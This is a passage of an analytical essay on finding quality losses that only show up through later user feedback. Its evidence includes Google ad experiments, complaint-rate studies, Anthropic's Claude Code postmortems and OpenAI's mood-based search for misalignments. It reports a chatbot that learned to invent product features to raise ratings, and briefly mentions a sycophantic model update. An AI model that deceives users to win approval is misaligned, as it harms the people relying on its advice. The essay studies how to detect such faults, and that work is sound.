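The first design adds a "post-period". One group of users sees the normal page for several months while another sees a page with, for example, more advertisements. Both groups then see identical pages. If the groups were alike at the start, any difference between them during this period must come from what they saw before. The team checked that they were alike by also showing them identical pages before the test. The drawback is that no result is available until the treatment is over.

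The second design gives results while the experiment is still running. Google recognises a browser by its cookie, a small file stored on the user's device. Each day the team draws a new random set of cookies from a large pool that otherwise gets the normal page, and shows them the extra advertisements for that day only. It then compares them with users who have seen the extra advertisements for months. Both groups see the same kind of page on the same day, so the difference between them measures the effect of long exposure.

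In an invented example, the normal page gets 100 clicks in a short test and a page with extra advertisements gets 105. Three months later, the page with extra advertisements gets 97 clicks from a group that has seen it throughout. If a comparison group that sees it for only one day still produces 105 clicks, long exposure has reduced clicks by about 8%. If the one-day group produces 101, long exposure explains a drop of only 4%, and something else, such as the season, explains the rest. If the normal page still gets 100 clicks, the extra advertisements now reduce clicks by 3%, although the short test showed a 5% gain.

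The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. After each change, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, with about the same learning rate in all ten cases. Early results can therefore help estimate the long-term effect. For example, if half of the change always happened within 30 days, a fall of 2% after 30 days would imply a fall of 3.5% after 90 days and 4% in the end.

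The team's conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes the change to the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked, meaning their relevance and the quality of the pages they lead to. The team could therefore predict long-term effects from immediately available measurements. In 2011 Google changed its ad-ranking formula to put more emphasis on users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

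This is Google's account of its own data, but the company acted on it by showing fewer advertisements, which makes it more credible. The evidence for the prediction model is narrower, because each data point took a study of about three months, several studies tested similar changes, and the team found changes to the user interface much harder to model.

The experiments also measured clicks rather than users' welfare. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used a nine-year experiment at Facebook in which some users saw no ads, and found no significant difference in welfare between them and other users. This is consistent with the Google result, because people can learn to ignore poor ads without suffering much from them.

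Google's team found ads blindness because it was looking for the effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on online experiments, notes that companies usually reserve such complex designs for the few cases where a team already suspects that users will change their behaviour. The Facebook study used a method that requires less foresight. The company's testing system keeps a "holdout" group that gets none of the changes under test, and comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined effect of many changes over years. A holdout can reveal a decline that nobody predicted, but only in something the company measures.

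### Ratings that wait for the outcome

A company that trains a chatbot on ratings can't easily wait three months for each one. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences of a conversation before collecting the rating.

They argue that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and that a chatbot can raise this expectation by exaggerating. A rating given after the outcome depends much less on the expectation, so exaggerating does less to raise the rating.

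In the main task, a customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, chooses between three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer, decides what to buy and judges which of two conversations was more satisfactory. With immediate feedback, it judges right after the conversation. With "partial hindsight", it first learns whether the product it bought meets the requirement. With "oracle hindsight", it first gets the full information.

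The experiment has a known true utility. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one is worth 1 and the other 0.77.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

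| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, the rating rose while the true utility fell. The chatbot had learned to claim features that products lacked or that the catalogue didn't specify. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and course advice. The model trained with hindsight on shopping conversations also did better outside shopping, averaging 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up statements, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate feedback.

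Two hundred people then tested two trained chatbots, with half using each one. Participants gave almost the same immediate ratings to both, 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated their chatbot again. The average fell to 2.65 for the first chatbot and stayed at 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, or how often buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

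For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the immediate rating had no significant correlation with true utility. It did not detect bad advice in this experiment, but the later rating did. The consequences were very mild, though, because participants chose an imaginary television and read on a screen a few minutes later that it lacked a feature.

### What the simulator has to know

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is less dangerous than a deceived customer, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. The last row of the table supports this, since even a weak simulator gave a positive true utility. But the chatbot still influences what customers buy, so if the simulator overrates a brand, training will favour a chatbot that recommends it.

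In ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the simulated customer's preference matched the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's choices 95% of the time. This is encouraging for decisions that depend on a price and a listed feature, but it provides no evidence about qualities outside the list. For example, if a television hums at night and the simulation covers only its listed features, the hum won't make a simulated customer regret buying it.

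In one of the paper's failure cases, the simulator reveals too little. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model met the requirement. The customer bought it and would then learn that its racks do adjust, which gives no reason for regret. The true utility was 770/950, or 0.81. Whether a cheaper model would have met the requirement is a credence quality for a customer who learns only about the product they bought. Oracle hindsight would reveal the loss, but only because someone has already listed all the alternatives.

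The simulation also has to cover enough time. In the theory behind RLHS, each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. If the benefit per step varies by at most R, stopping after N steps can misjudge the difference between two chatbots by up to

γᴺ⁺¹R / (1 − γ).

With weekly steps, γ = 0.9 and a weekly benefit between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10. A ten-week simulation can get the total wrong by up to 3.1, and a fifty-week simulation by less than 0.05. A fault that appears after six months can easily be missing from the ten-week simulation.

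In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) waited for real consequences instead. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations, and asked again when they opened an email that seemed related to an earlier conversation. This gave 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those.

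Trust was the only one of five qualities whose average changed significantly (p = 0.045). If the five tests were independent, chance would produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time, so this is weak evidence. The participants' reasons are more informative. One confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from a colleague that it had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful, but needed help from YouTube and was disappointed by the meal.

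### An argument for evidence from use

These studies support a more general argument about omitted qualities.

1. People find out that a quality has fallen only through information that depends on that quality.
2. Before release, such information comes from specifications, tests, judges, experts and past data.
3. For some qualities, none of these sources depends on the quality, because nobody has thought of it, because it turns on the user's circumstances, or because it appears only over time or across many users.
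4. So the first evidence that such a quality has fallen comes from use.

The first step is almost true by definition, but it concerns a fall in quality, not the omission. Anyone who thinks of courtesy can notice that the formula "tickets closed per dollar" leaves it out, even without seeing a rude reply.

Information can also depend on a quality indirectly. For example, Google's team could use the relevance of today's advertisements to predict users' willingness to click next spring. Such a prediction counts as a detector as long as the two remain linked, but the link may break if the company starts to optimise its measure of relevance.

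### Looking for the fault before release

A company can also simulate its users, a source missing from the list in the second step. Simulation may expose faults that no fixed test covers, because a conversation can go in directions the developers didn't plan. But current simulators imitate people imperfectly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real participants on customer-service tasks. On an index of how closely behaviour and feedback resemble those of real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, and humans scored 92.7.

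In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the assistant's performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They also revealed different failures from the ones real people encountered. Simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a simulation may miss faults that affect the customers developers know least.

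Domain experts and records of similar products are often better sources. A company that has run a support department for ten years has records of what went wrong when its staff gave similar advice. For example, an assistant might tell customers with a slow connection to unplug the router for a minute. This is harmless for most people, but it cuts off a customer whose medical alarm uses the same connection. An experienced technician may know about this problem, and old tickets may mention it. These records help less with faults that human staff never had, such as inventing a plausible-sounding policy.

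People can detect a fault that nobody thought of beforehand. They may notice something wrong in a reply without having a name for it, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o before its launch. Detection before release depends on whether anyone who sees the work by then would react to the missing quality.

Some effects across many users can also be predicted before release. If the assistant tells 5,000 customers to phone at nine on Monday, and the phone line can handle 500 calls an hour, no single conversation looks wrong. But anyone who thought to compare the two numbers could predict the overload.

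The strongest support for the third step comes from qualities that people have thought of, and so know to measure, but still can't predict. Google's team suspected ads blindness, but it needed months of real use to learn how large the effect was and what caused it. Similarly, an engineer may suspect that a repair won't last but have no quicker way to find out than to wait.

Staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first. It still reveals faults only through use, but fewer people suffer from a fault before the company finds it. It works poorly for rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including anyone affected, while a trial with 30,000 has about a 95% chance. A two-week trial of any size will miss a fault that takes two months to appear.

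### What use can reveal

Evidence from use includes customers' behaviour as well as their complaints. Customers reopen tickets, return products and close their accounts, often without explaining why. Google learned about ads blindness from the clicks of people who may not have noticed that their habits had changed. Behavioural data covers customers who would never write to the company, but it doesn't identify the cause. A customer may leave because of a false promise or because a competitor is cheaper.

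Evidence from use includes delayed feedback, meaning the user's own later reaction, but some evidence doesn't come from users. For example, if the assistant promises a refund and the payment system has no record of one, the company can find the mistake before the customer does.

For credence qualities, which users can't verify even after use, a user's reaction may be no evidence at all. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small language models every night on whichever of the day's attempts a judge accepted. One judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction. In a shopping task, the simulated users knew whether they had got the right product. For two weeks, the best version of this judge kept four of five models close to those trained on the true outcome, though they declined later. In a customer-service task, the simulated customers saw the conversation but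 not the database, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant had changed their booking. There, 80% of the attempts the judge accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

Kongsilp reports that the judge read these reactions correctly. The customers were sincerely grateful, but their reactions couldn't convey information they didn't have. The 80% partly reflects how hard the task was. If customers thank an assistant equally often whether or not it succeeds, the share of failures among the thanked attempts equals the overall failure rate. Even training on the true outcome lowered the overall score in this task, so poor feedback can't explain all of the damage. The customers were also simulated, and the models were very small. But real customers can't complain about a booking error they haven't discovered either.

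Some of these qualities can become experience qualities if the wait is long enough. The traveller, for example, discovers the error at the airport. But the customer who got $30 instead of $50 may never discover it, in which case they won't complain, reopen the ticket or cancel their account over it. An auditor who knows the rules can find the error by comparing the payment with the amount owed, but the same person could have checked sample replies before release.

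### When delayed feedback is the only detector

Whether a fault can be detected only through delayed feedback depends on which other checks are considered. Many faults fit this description if we consider only the checks a company actually ran, but some of these just show that the company checked too little. Far fewer fit if we include every check the company could reasonably have run with what people knew at the time. The sycophantic GPT-4o update doesn't fit under either standard, since the testers' unease was already evidence of the problem.

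Once users have revealed a fault, the company can write a test for it, as Google's team did when it learned to predict ads blindness from ad quality. The next version with the same fault may then fail the test before anyone uses it. But if the fault takes a long time to appear and nobody finds an early sign of it, the company may have to wait again with every version.

Let x be the result of any check that the company could reasonably have run before release, or any record it can read afterwards without a reaction from users. Let y be users' later reactions. With all other qualities held constant, delayed feedback is the only detector of a fall in an omitted quality when

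P(x | quality fell) = P(x | quality did not fall) for every x, and

P(y | quality fell) ≠ P(y | quality did not fall).

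## Complaints as a measuring instrument

Users' reactions to a fall in quality help only if the company notices them. If one affected customer in a thousand writes in, those complaints may be too few to stand out from the ones that arrive every week anyway. So a company that relies on complaints needs to know what share of affected customers complain and how much the number of complaints varies for other reasons.

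### Voice and exit

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) describes Hirschman's main question as how market structure affects the choice between them. It cites a later model by Gans and colleagues that predicts more complaints in markets with fewer competitors. Tweets to American airlines supported the prediction.

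Suppose a company's support assistant gives 1,000 customers the wrong refund deadline. If they have nowhere else to go, 100 might complain and 10 might leave. If they can easily switch to a competitor, 20 might complain and 200 might leave. The company would get a fifth as many complaints about the same fault, so if it counted only complaints, it could mistake the arrival of a competitor for an improvement in its own service.

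It is also hard to tell why a user has left. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of users' messages to a chatbot contain positive feedback, because people often end the conversation once they are satisfied. People who give up also end the conversation, and the two cases can look identical.

Watching people for longer helps only a little. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant at Google. They scored the sentiment of each developer's messages over four weeks, then checked whether the developer used the assistant in the next four. Developers with more negative messages were less likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back.

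### How many people complain

*Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025) asked people in the United Kingdom about purchases that had caused them stress, cost them money or taken up their time during the past year. People took some action, such as asking a friend for help or posting a review, in 78% of nearly 10,000 incidents. They contacted the seller in 75% of the cases where they acted, so sellers heard directly about a little under 60% of the problems.

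The most common reasons for doing nothing were that the problem was not serious enough (27%) and that complaining seemed unlikely to work (21%). The median product cost £100 when people acted and £60 when they did not. Complaints therefore underrepresent small losses, even when many people suffer them.

Fraud victims complain less. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used three American surveys and found that about 45% of victims complained to someone other than family and friends. About 30% complained to a seller or manufacturer, and 4.8% to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about companies. Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. Of people who paid for something that never arrived, 43% complained to the seller or manufacturer, compared with 6% of those who bought a fraudulent computer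 repair. This may be partly because customers can easily tell that a parcel is missing but not whether a repair was needed, which is a credence quality.

Raval compared the number of complaints with the number of known victims in nine legal cases. In each, the authorities had both the company's customer records and the complaints that agencies and similar bodies had received about it. The rate ranged from 0.35 to 144 complaints per 1,000 victims. It never exceeded 7.3 in the five cases with average losses of roughly $110 or less, and was always above 28 in the four with average losses of about $500 or more.

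These rates differ partly because some complaints benefit the person making them more than others do. Someone who complains to a shop may get a refund, while a report to an agency mostly helps other people. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) therefore describes such reports as a public good. Clicking thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply is more like reporting to an agency, since the person who clicks usually gets nothing back.

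In the Google study, developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, while an automated classifier found negative sentiment in about 7%. Developers therefore gave a thumbs-down to at most about one in twelve of the turns the classifier labeled negative. When Nam and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 85% of the classifier's negative labels.

Many people give no sign of a problem. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Claude found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of these failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the user did, and 9% were mixed.

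The 79% probably overstates how often people choose to stay silent, because in most of the conversations the user wrote only one message and had no later chance to object. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures showed no overt sign. The labels are also uncertain. Two models labelling failures agreed on 94% of conversations, but they may share mistakes, and they worked from a summary of signals instead of the full text.

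Potts and Sudhof then had newer models answer 2,000 of the same opening messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. These results are not evidence about today's users, because no user saw the new answers.

### Who complains

A low complaint rate makes the count noisier, and the count is also biased because some groups complain less than others. Addario and colleagues found that younger people and people in financial difficulty were more likely to have problems and less likely to act on them. Anderson found that more educated fraud victims were more likely to complain.

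Raval compared complaints with victims by postal area. Complaints per victim fall by 61% as the share of black residents rises from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. The gap did not shrink when victims lost thousands of dollars and had a strong reason to find out where to complain. Raval therefore thinks lower social trust is a better explanation than not knowing where to complain.

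The evidence on ethnicity is mixed. Differences between racial and ethnic groups in Anderson's surveys were not statistically significant overall. Those surveys covered complaints to anyone, including sellers and banks, while Raval's data cover complaints to agencies and similar bodies. His data also describe neighbourhoods, not individuals.

Where such gaps exist, the raw count can be badly misleading. Heavily black areas sent only slightly more complaints per person than areas with few black residents. After Raval gave more weight to complaints from areas where victims rarely complain, the estimated rate of victimisation was more than three times as high.

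A company could calculate similar weights from a fault whose victims it can identify. Suppose payment records show that the assistant underpaid 1,200 English-speaking customers and 800 Spanish-speaking ones. If 24 of the English speakers and 8 of the Spanish speakers complained, the rates are 2% and 1%, so the company should count each complaint from a Spanish speaker twice. These weights may not apply to other faults, because Spanish speakers might complain less than English speakers about money but just as much about rudeness.

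Chatbot users also differ in how easily they can spot a mistake. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and are often experts. A company that ranks problems by number of complaints may therefore keep improving its chatbot's coding while errors in other subjects go unreported.

### Telling a fault from an ordinary week

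Suppose the support assistant handles a million sessions a week and gets an average of 1,000 complaints, with a weekly standard deviation of 100. An update then introduces a fault that affects 2% of sessions, and 1% of the affected customers complain. This adds 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 200 complaints a week, which is only two standard deviations.

If weekly totals follow a bell curve, a company that investigates every total of 1,200 or more will have a false alarm about once in 44 weeks. This fault will trigger an investigation in only about half of the weeks it lasts. Raising the threshold to 1,300 makes false alarms very rare, but then the fault triggers an investigation in only one week in six.

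Most of this variation has causes that affect all customers, such as holidays, price changes or a story in the news. If customers complained independently of each other at a constant rate, a count of 1,000 would have a standard deviation of only √1,000, or about 32. Comparing two groups of customers in the same weeks removes the effects of these shared causes.

The company could give the update to a random 10% of customers. This group normally sends 100 complaints a week and everyone else sends 900. If a holiday raises complaints by a fifth, the numbers become 120 and 1,080, so the small group still sends a ninth as many as the rest. The fault adds 20 complaints a week to the small group, while chance variation is about √100 = 10, or 10.5 after including variation in the other customers' 900 complaints. After four weeks, there are 80 extra complaints and the chance variation is about 20.

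| Who gets the update | Comparison | Extra complaints | Typical variation | Sessions the fault touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one week | Earlier weeks | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 10% of customers, one week | Other customers | 20 | about 10 | 2,000 |
| 10% of customers, four weeks | Other customers | 80 | about 20 | 8,000 |
| 50% of customers, one week | Other customers | 100 | about 32 | 10,000 |

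After one week, the 10% trial gives no clearer a result than the total for all customers, but it exposes a tenth as many people. The trial also becomes more reliable with time. Over four weeks, the total for all customers would improve just as much if each week's swing were independent of the last. But a price rise can raise complaints for months, and then the extra weeks add little.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The company must choose the 10% at random, because volunteers might complain more than other customers. It must know which version each complaint is about. Shared events must change complaints in both groups by the same proportion, and affected customers must complain during the trial. Complaints must be independent. If everyone who complains writes four times, the usual 100 complaints come from 25 people. The chance variation is then 4 × √25 = 20, so the 20 extra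 complaints are only one standard deviation. A widely shared post about the update could also prompt complaints from people who never had it.

In general, the extra complaints divided by the chance variation come to roughly

ac√(n/b),

where n is the number of sessions with the update, a is the share that the fault touches, c is the share of affected customers who complain, and b is the normal number of complaints per session. Here it is 0.02 × 0.01 × √(100,000/0.001) = 2. Because n is under the square root and c is not, customers who complain half as often need four times as many sessions. A fault confined to such a group would take sixteen weeks to show as clearly as the original fault did in four.

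The value of c is also the hardest to know. Across the range of rates in Raval's cases, the fault would add between 7 and about 2,900 complaints a week to the total for all customers. The design of the complaint form also affects how many complaints arrive. In October 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission, which collects reports of fraud, made its online form shorter and clearer. Grosz and Raval found that completed complaints rose by 28% although no more people visited the site. The same increase at the support company would add 280 complaints a week, more than the fault does.

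Sorting complaints by subject can help more than waiting. Suppose the fault makes the assistant forget what customers have told it, and 5% of ordinary complaints are about forgetting. The 10% group normally sends 5 such complaints a week, and 25 with the fault. The increase would be obvious after one week, provided someone recognises that the complaints are about the same thing.

### Three changes to Claude Code

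Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, reads a programmer's files and writes and runs code. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter delays | The tool seemed less intelligent |
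| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper and faster resumption | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| An instruction limiting the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Fewer words | Worse code |

Anthropic changed a setting, the software around the model, and the model's instructions, not a trained reward. But each change was meant to reduce something easy to count (seconds, computing cost or words), so the risk to quality was similar.

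Anthropic knew about the loss from lower reasoning effort but underweighted it. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Such tests can measure a loss but not how much users mind it. When people complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Their settings alone might have suggested that they were content with medium effort. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

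The forgetfulness came from a software bug. Anthropic had meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but the program cleared it again at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, so a change intended to save money probably cost some users more. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and staff use of the product all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

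The word limit caused a decline that several weeks of Anthropic's internal testing had not detected. The limit was 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the limit.

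Anthropic began to investigate in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times. In early April, one person might have had the lower effort setting, another might have had both that setting and the bug, and a third who chose high effort and never left a session idle might have had neither problem. Together their reports looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

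Anthropic says it could find and fix the causes because users sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online. A specific example can help engineers find a cause when a count of complaints can't. If a user writes that the tool forgets its plan after a lunch break, an engineer knows to leave a session idle for an hour and try again. Tests on new sessions would never trigger the bug, however many were run.

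Each of these problems could have been detected without later feedback. Tests had already shown the loss from lower effort, and a broader evaluation could have revealed the effect of the word limit before release. A test that resumed idle sessions might have exposed the bug. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code and enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Complaints still mattered a great deal because Anthropic had not run the checks that would have made them unnecessary.

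### How far to trust the company's account

Outsiders can check when Anthropic changed the product more easily than they can check why, or whether its list of causes is complete. Nine days before the postmortem, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. A spokesperson had said publicly that the company does not degrade its models to better serve demand. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, some users still suspected after the postmortem that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to save money rather than to reduce delay.

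The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. She analysed 6,852 session files and concluded that Claude Code had shifted from reading widely before making changes to editing straight away. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning. InfoQ notes that the symptoms she reported closely match the three causes, though the postmortem does not confirm all her claims.

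The dates fit less well. Nolan reports that Laurenzo found the shift between late February and early March, so it may have begun before the 4 March change. Her dating could be imprecise, or something else could have contributed. Cherny mentioned one other change, a feature introduced in early February that lets the model decide how much to reason. The postmortem does not discuss it.

Anthropic's account of its three mistakes is credible because the company had little to gain from inventing them. The account is weaker evidence that there were no others.

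### The same difficulty in 2025

A similar episode had occurred the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the third could discard the most probable next word. None was a deliberate trade of quality for speed, unlike the effort setting of 2026.

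The routing error shows how a fault can grow without a new release. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. After a routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August, it affected 16% in the worst hour. For the support assistant, a fault affecting 0.8% of sessions would add 80 complaints a week, less than one standard deviation, while a full week at 16% would add 1,600. A user's later messages often went to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other.

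Anthropic already released changes to small groups first, as in the 10% trial. That was not enough to catch the problem, partly because the company had no clear way to connect online reports to particular changes. When negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately suspect that day's change to traffic. The evaluations also missed the problem, in part because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

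After the 2026 episode, Anthropic promised gradual releases and a waiting period for any change that might trade away intelligence. It also promised to test every change to the instructions broadly and to have more staff use the public version. These are sensible remedies, but the gradual releases will help most if Anthropic can also link each complaint to a version.

### Reading conversations where the mood worsens

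People who never file a complaint may still become irritable or discouraged in what they write. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used such changes to search for faults in ChatGPT. Reasoning models look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused this, and explain the problem with quotations. They then group similar problems.

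Conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Mood is therefore a useful but far from complete guide to where violations occur. OpenAI has not published the real rates, but suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and violations occur in 4% of these and 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, 400 of the 10,000 with worsening mood would contain violations, as would 1,800 of the other 90,000. A search based on mood would miss more than four-fifths of the conversations with violations, and 96% of the conversations it selected would contain none.

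A user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request did not specify whether to delete only some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. Sheahan comments that the mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's reaction.

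This is partly right. Only the user knew which reading was correct, so a reviewer who saw the code could not have been sure it was wrong. But the request itself was ambiguous, and a reviewer could have objected to answering it with irreversible code. The Model Spec already tells the model to ask for clarification when appropriate.

The judges found some problems that the users did not seem to have noticed. In a related case, a distressed user asked ChatGPT to improve a message begging someone for a gift card. The judge opened the conversation because of the distress and then recognised a possible romance scam, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. In such cases the judge chooses the conversation because of the user's mood but finds the fault by reading it, so the judge has no reason to open a conversation in which the user cheerfully accepts a false answer.

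More capable models were better judges. GPT-5 outperformed the older o3, and o3 outperformed the still older o1, at both finding real problems without false alarms and matching human experts' estimates of severity. But problems were more common in the test than in ordinary traffic, which makes false alarms look less important than they are. Suppose a judge finds 80% of real problems and wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations. If half of the conversations contain a problem, 94% of its flags are correct. If only 1% do, 14% are correct, and most of the flags people checked would be false alarms.

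The judges also reproduced known differences between three versions of ChatGPT, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone, without being told what to look for. This is a reasonable check that they respond to real differences, but it tests them only on faults that people had already described. OpenAI used mood to guide the search but not as a training target, which avoids teaching the model to keep users calm instead of solving their problems.

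### Private conversations and unattended work

OpenAI's judges read only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. If people with confidential work are more likely to refuse, faults in that kind of work will be harder to find. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its privacy controls had slowed the search for the bugs, because they limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported. A report can therefore alert engineers to a fault and give them access to the evidence, while users who leave without reporting anything provide neither.

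In automated work there may be no user to react. InfoQ quotes one Reddit user who says that people notice a drop in quality when they work with Claude Code directly, but that in an automated process it can stay hidden until three tasks later. Suppose one program asks a model to extract prices from contracts each night, a second copies them into a database, and a third sends invoices. If the model starts to misread discounts, nobody is there to click thumbs-down. The first complaint may come a month later, from a customer with a wrong invoice who has never heard of the model and writes to the accounts department.

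The company running this process could include a few contracts with known prices every night and check the results. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic similarly said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. Checking known prices would catch misread discounts, but it wouldn't show that the model had stopped mentioning an unusual cancellation clause, unless someone thought to test for that or still reads some of the contracts.
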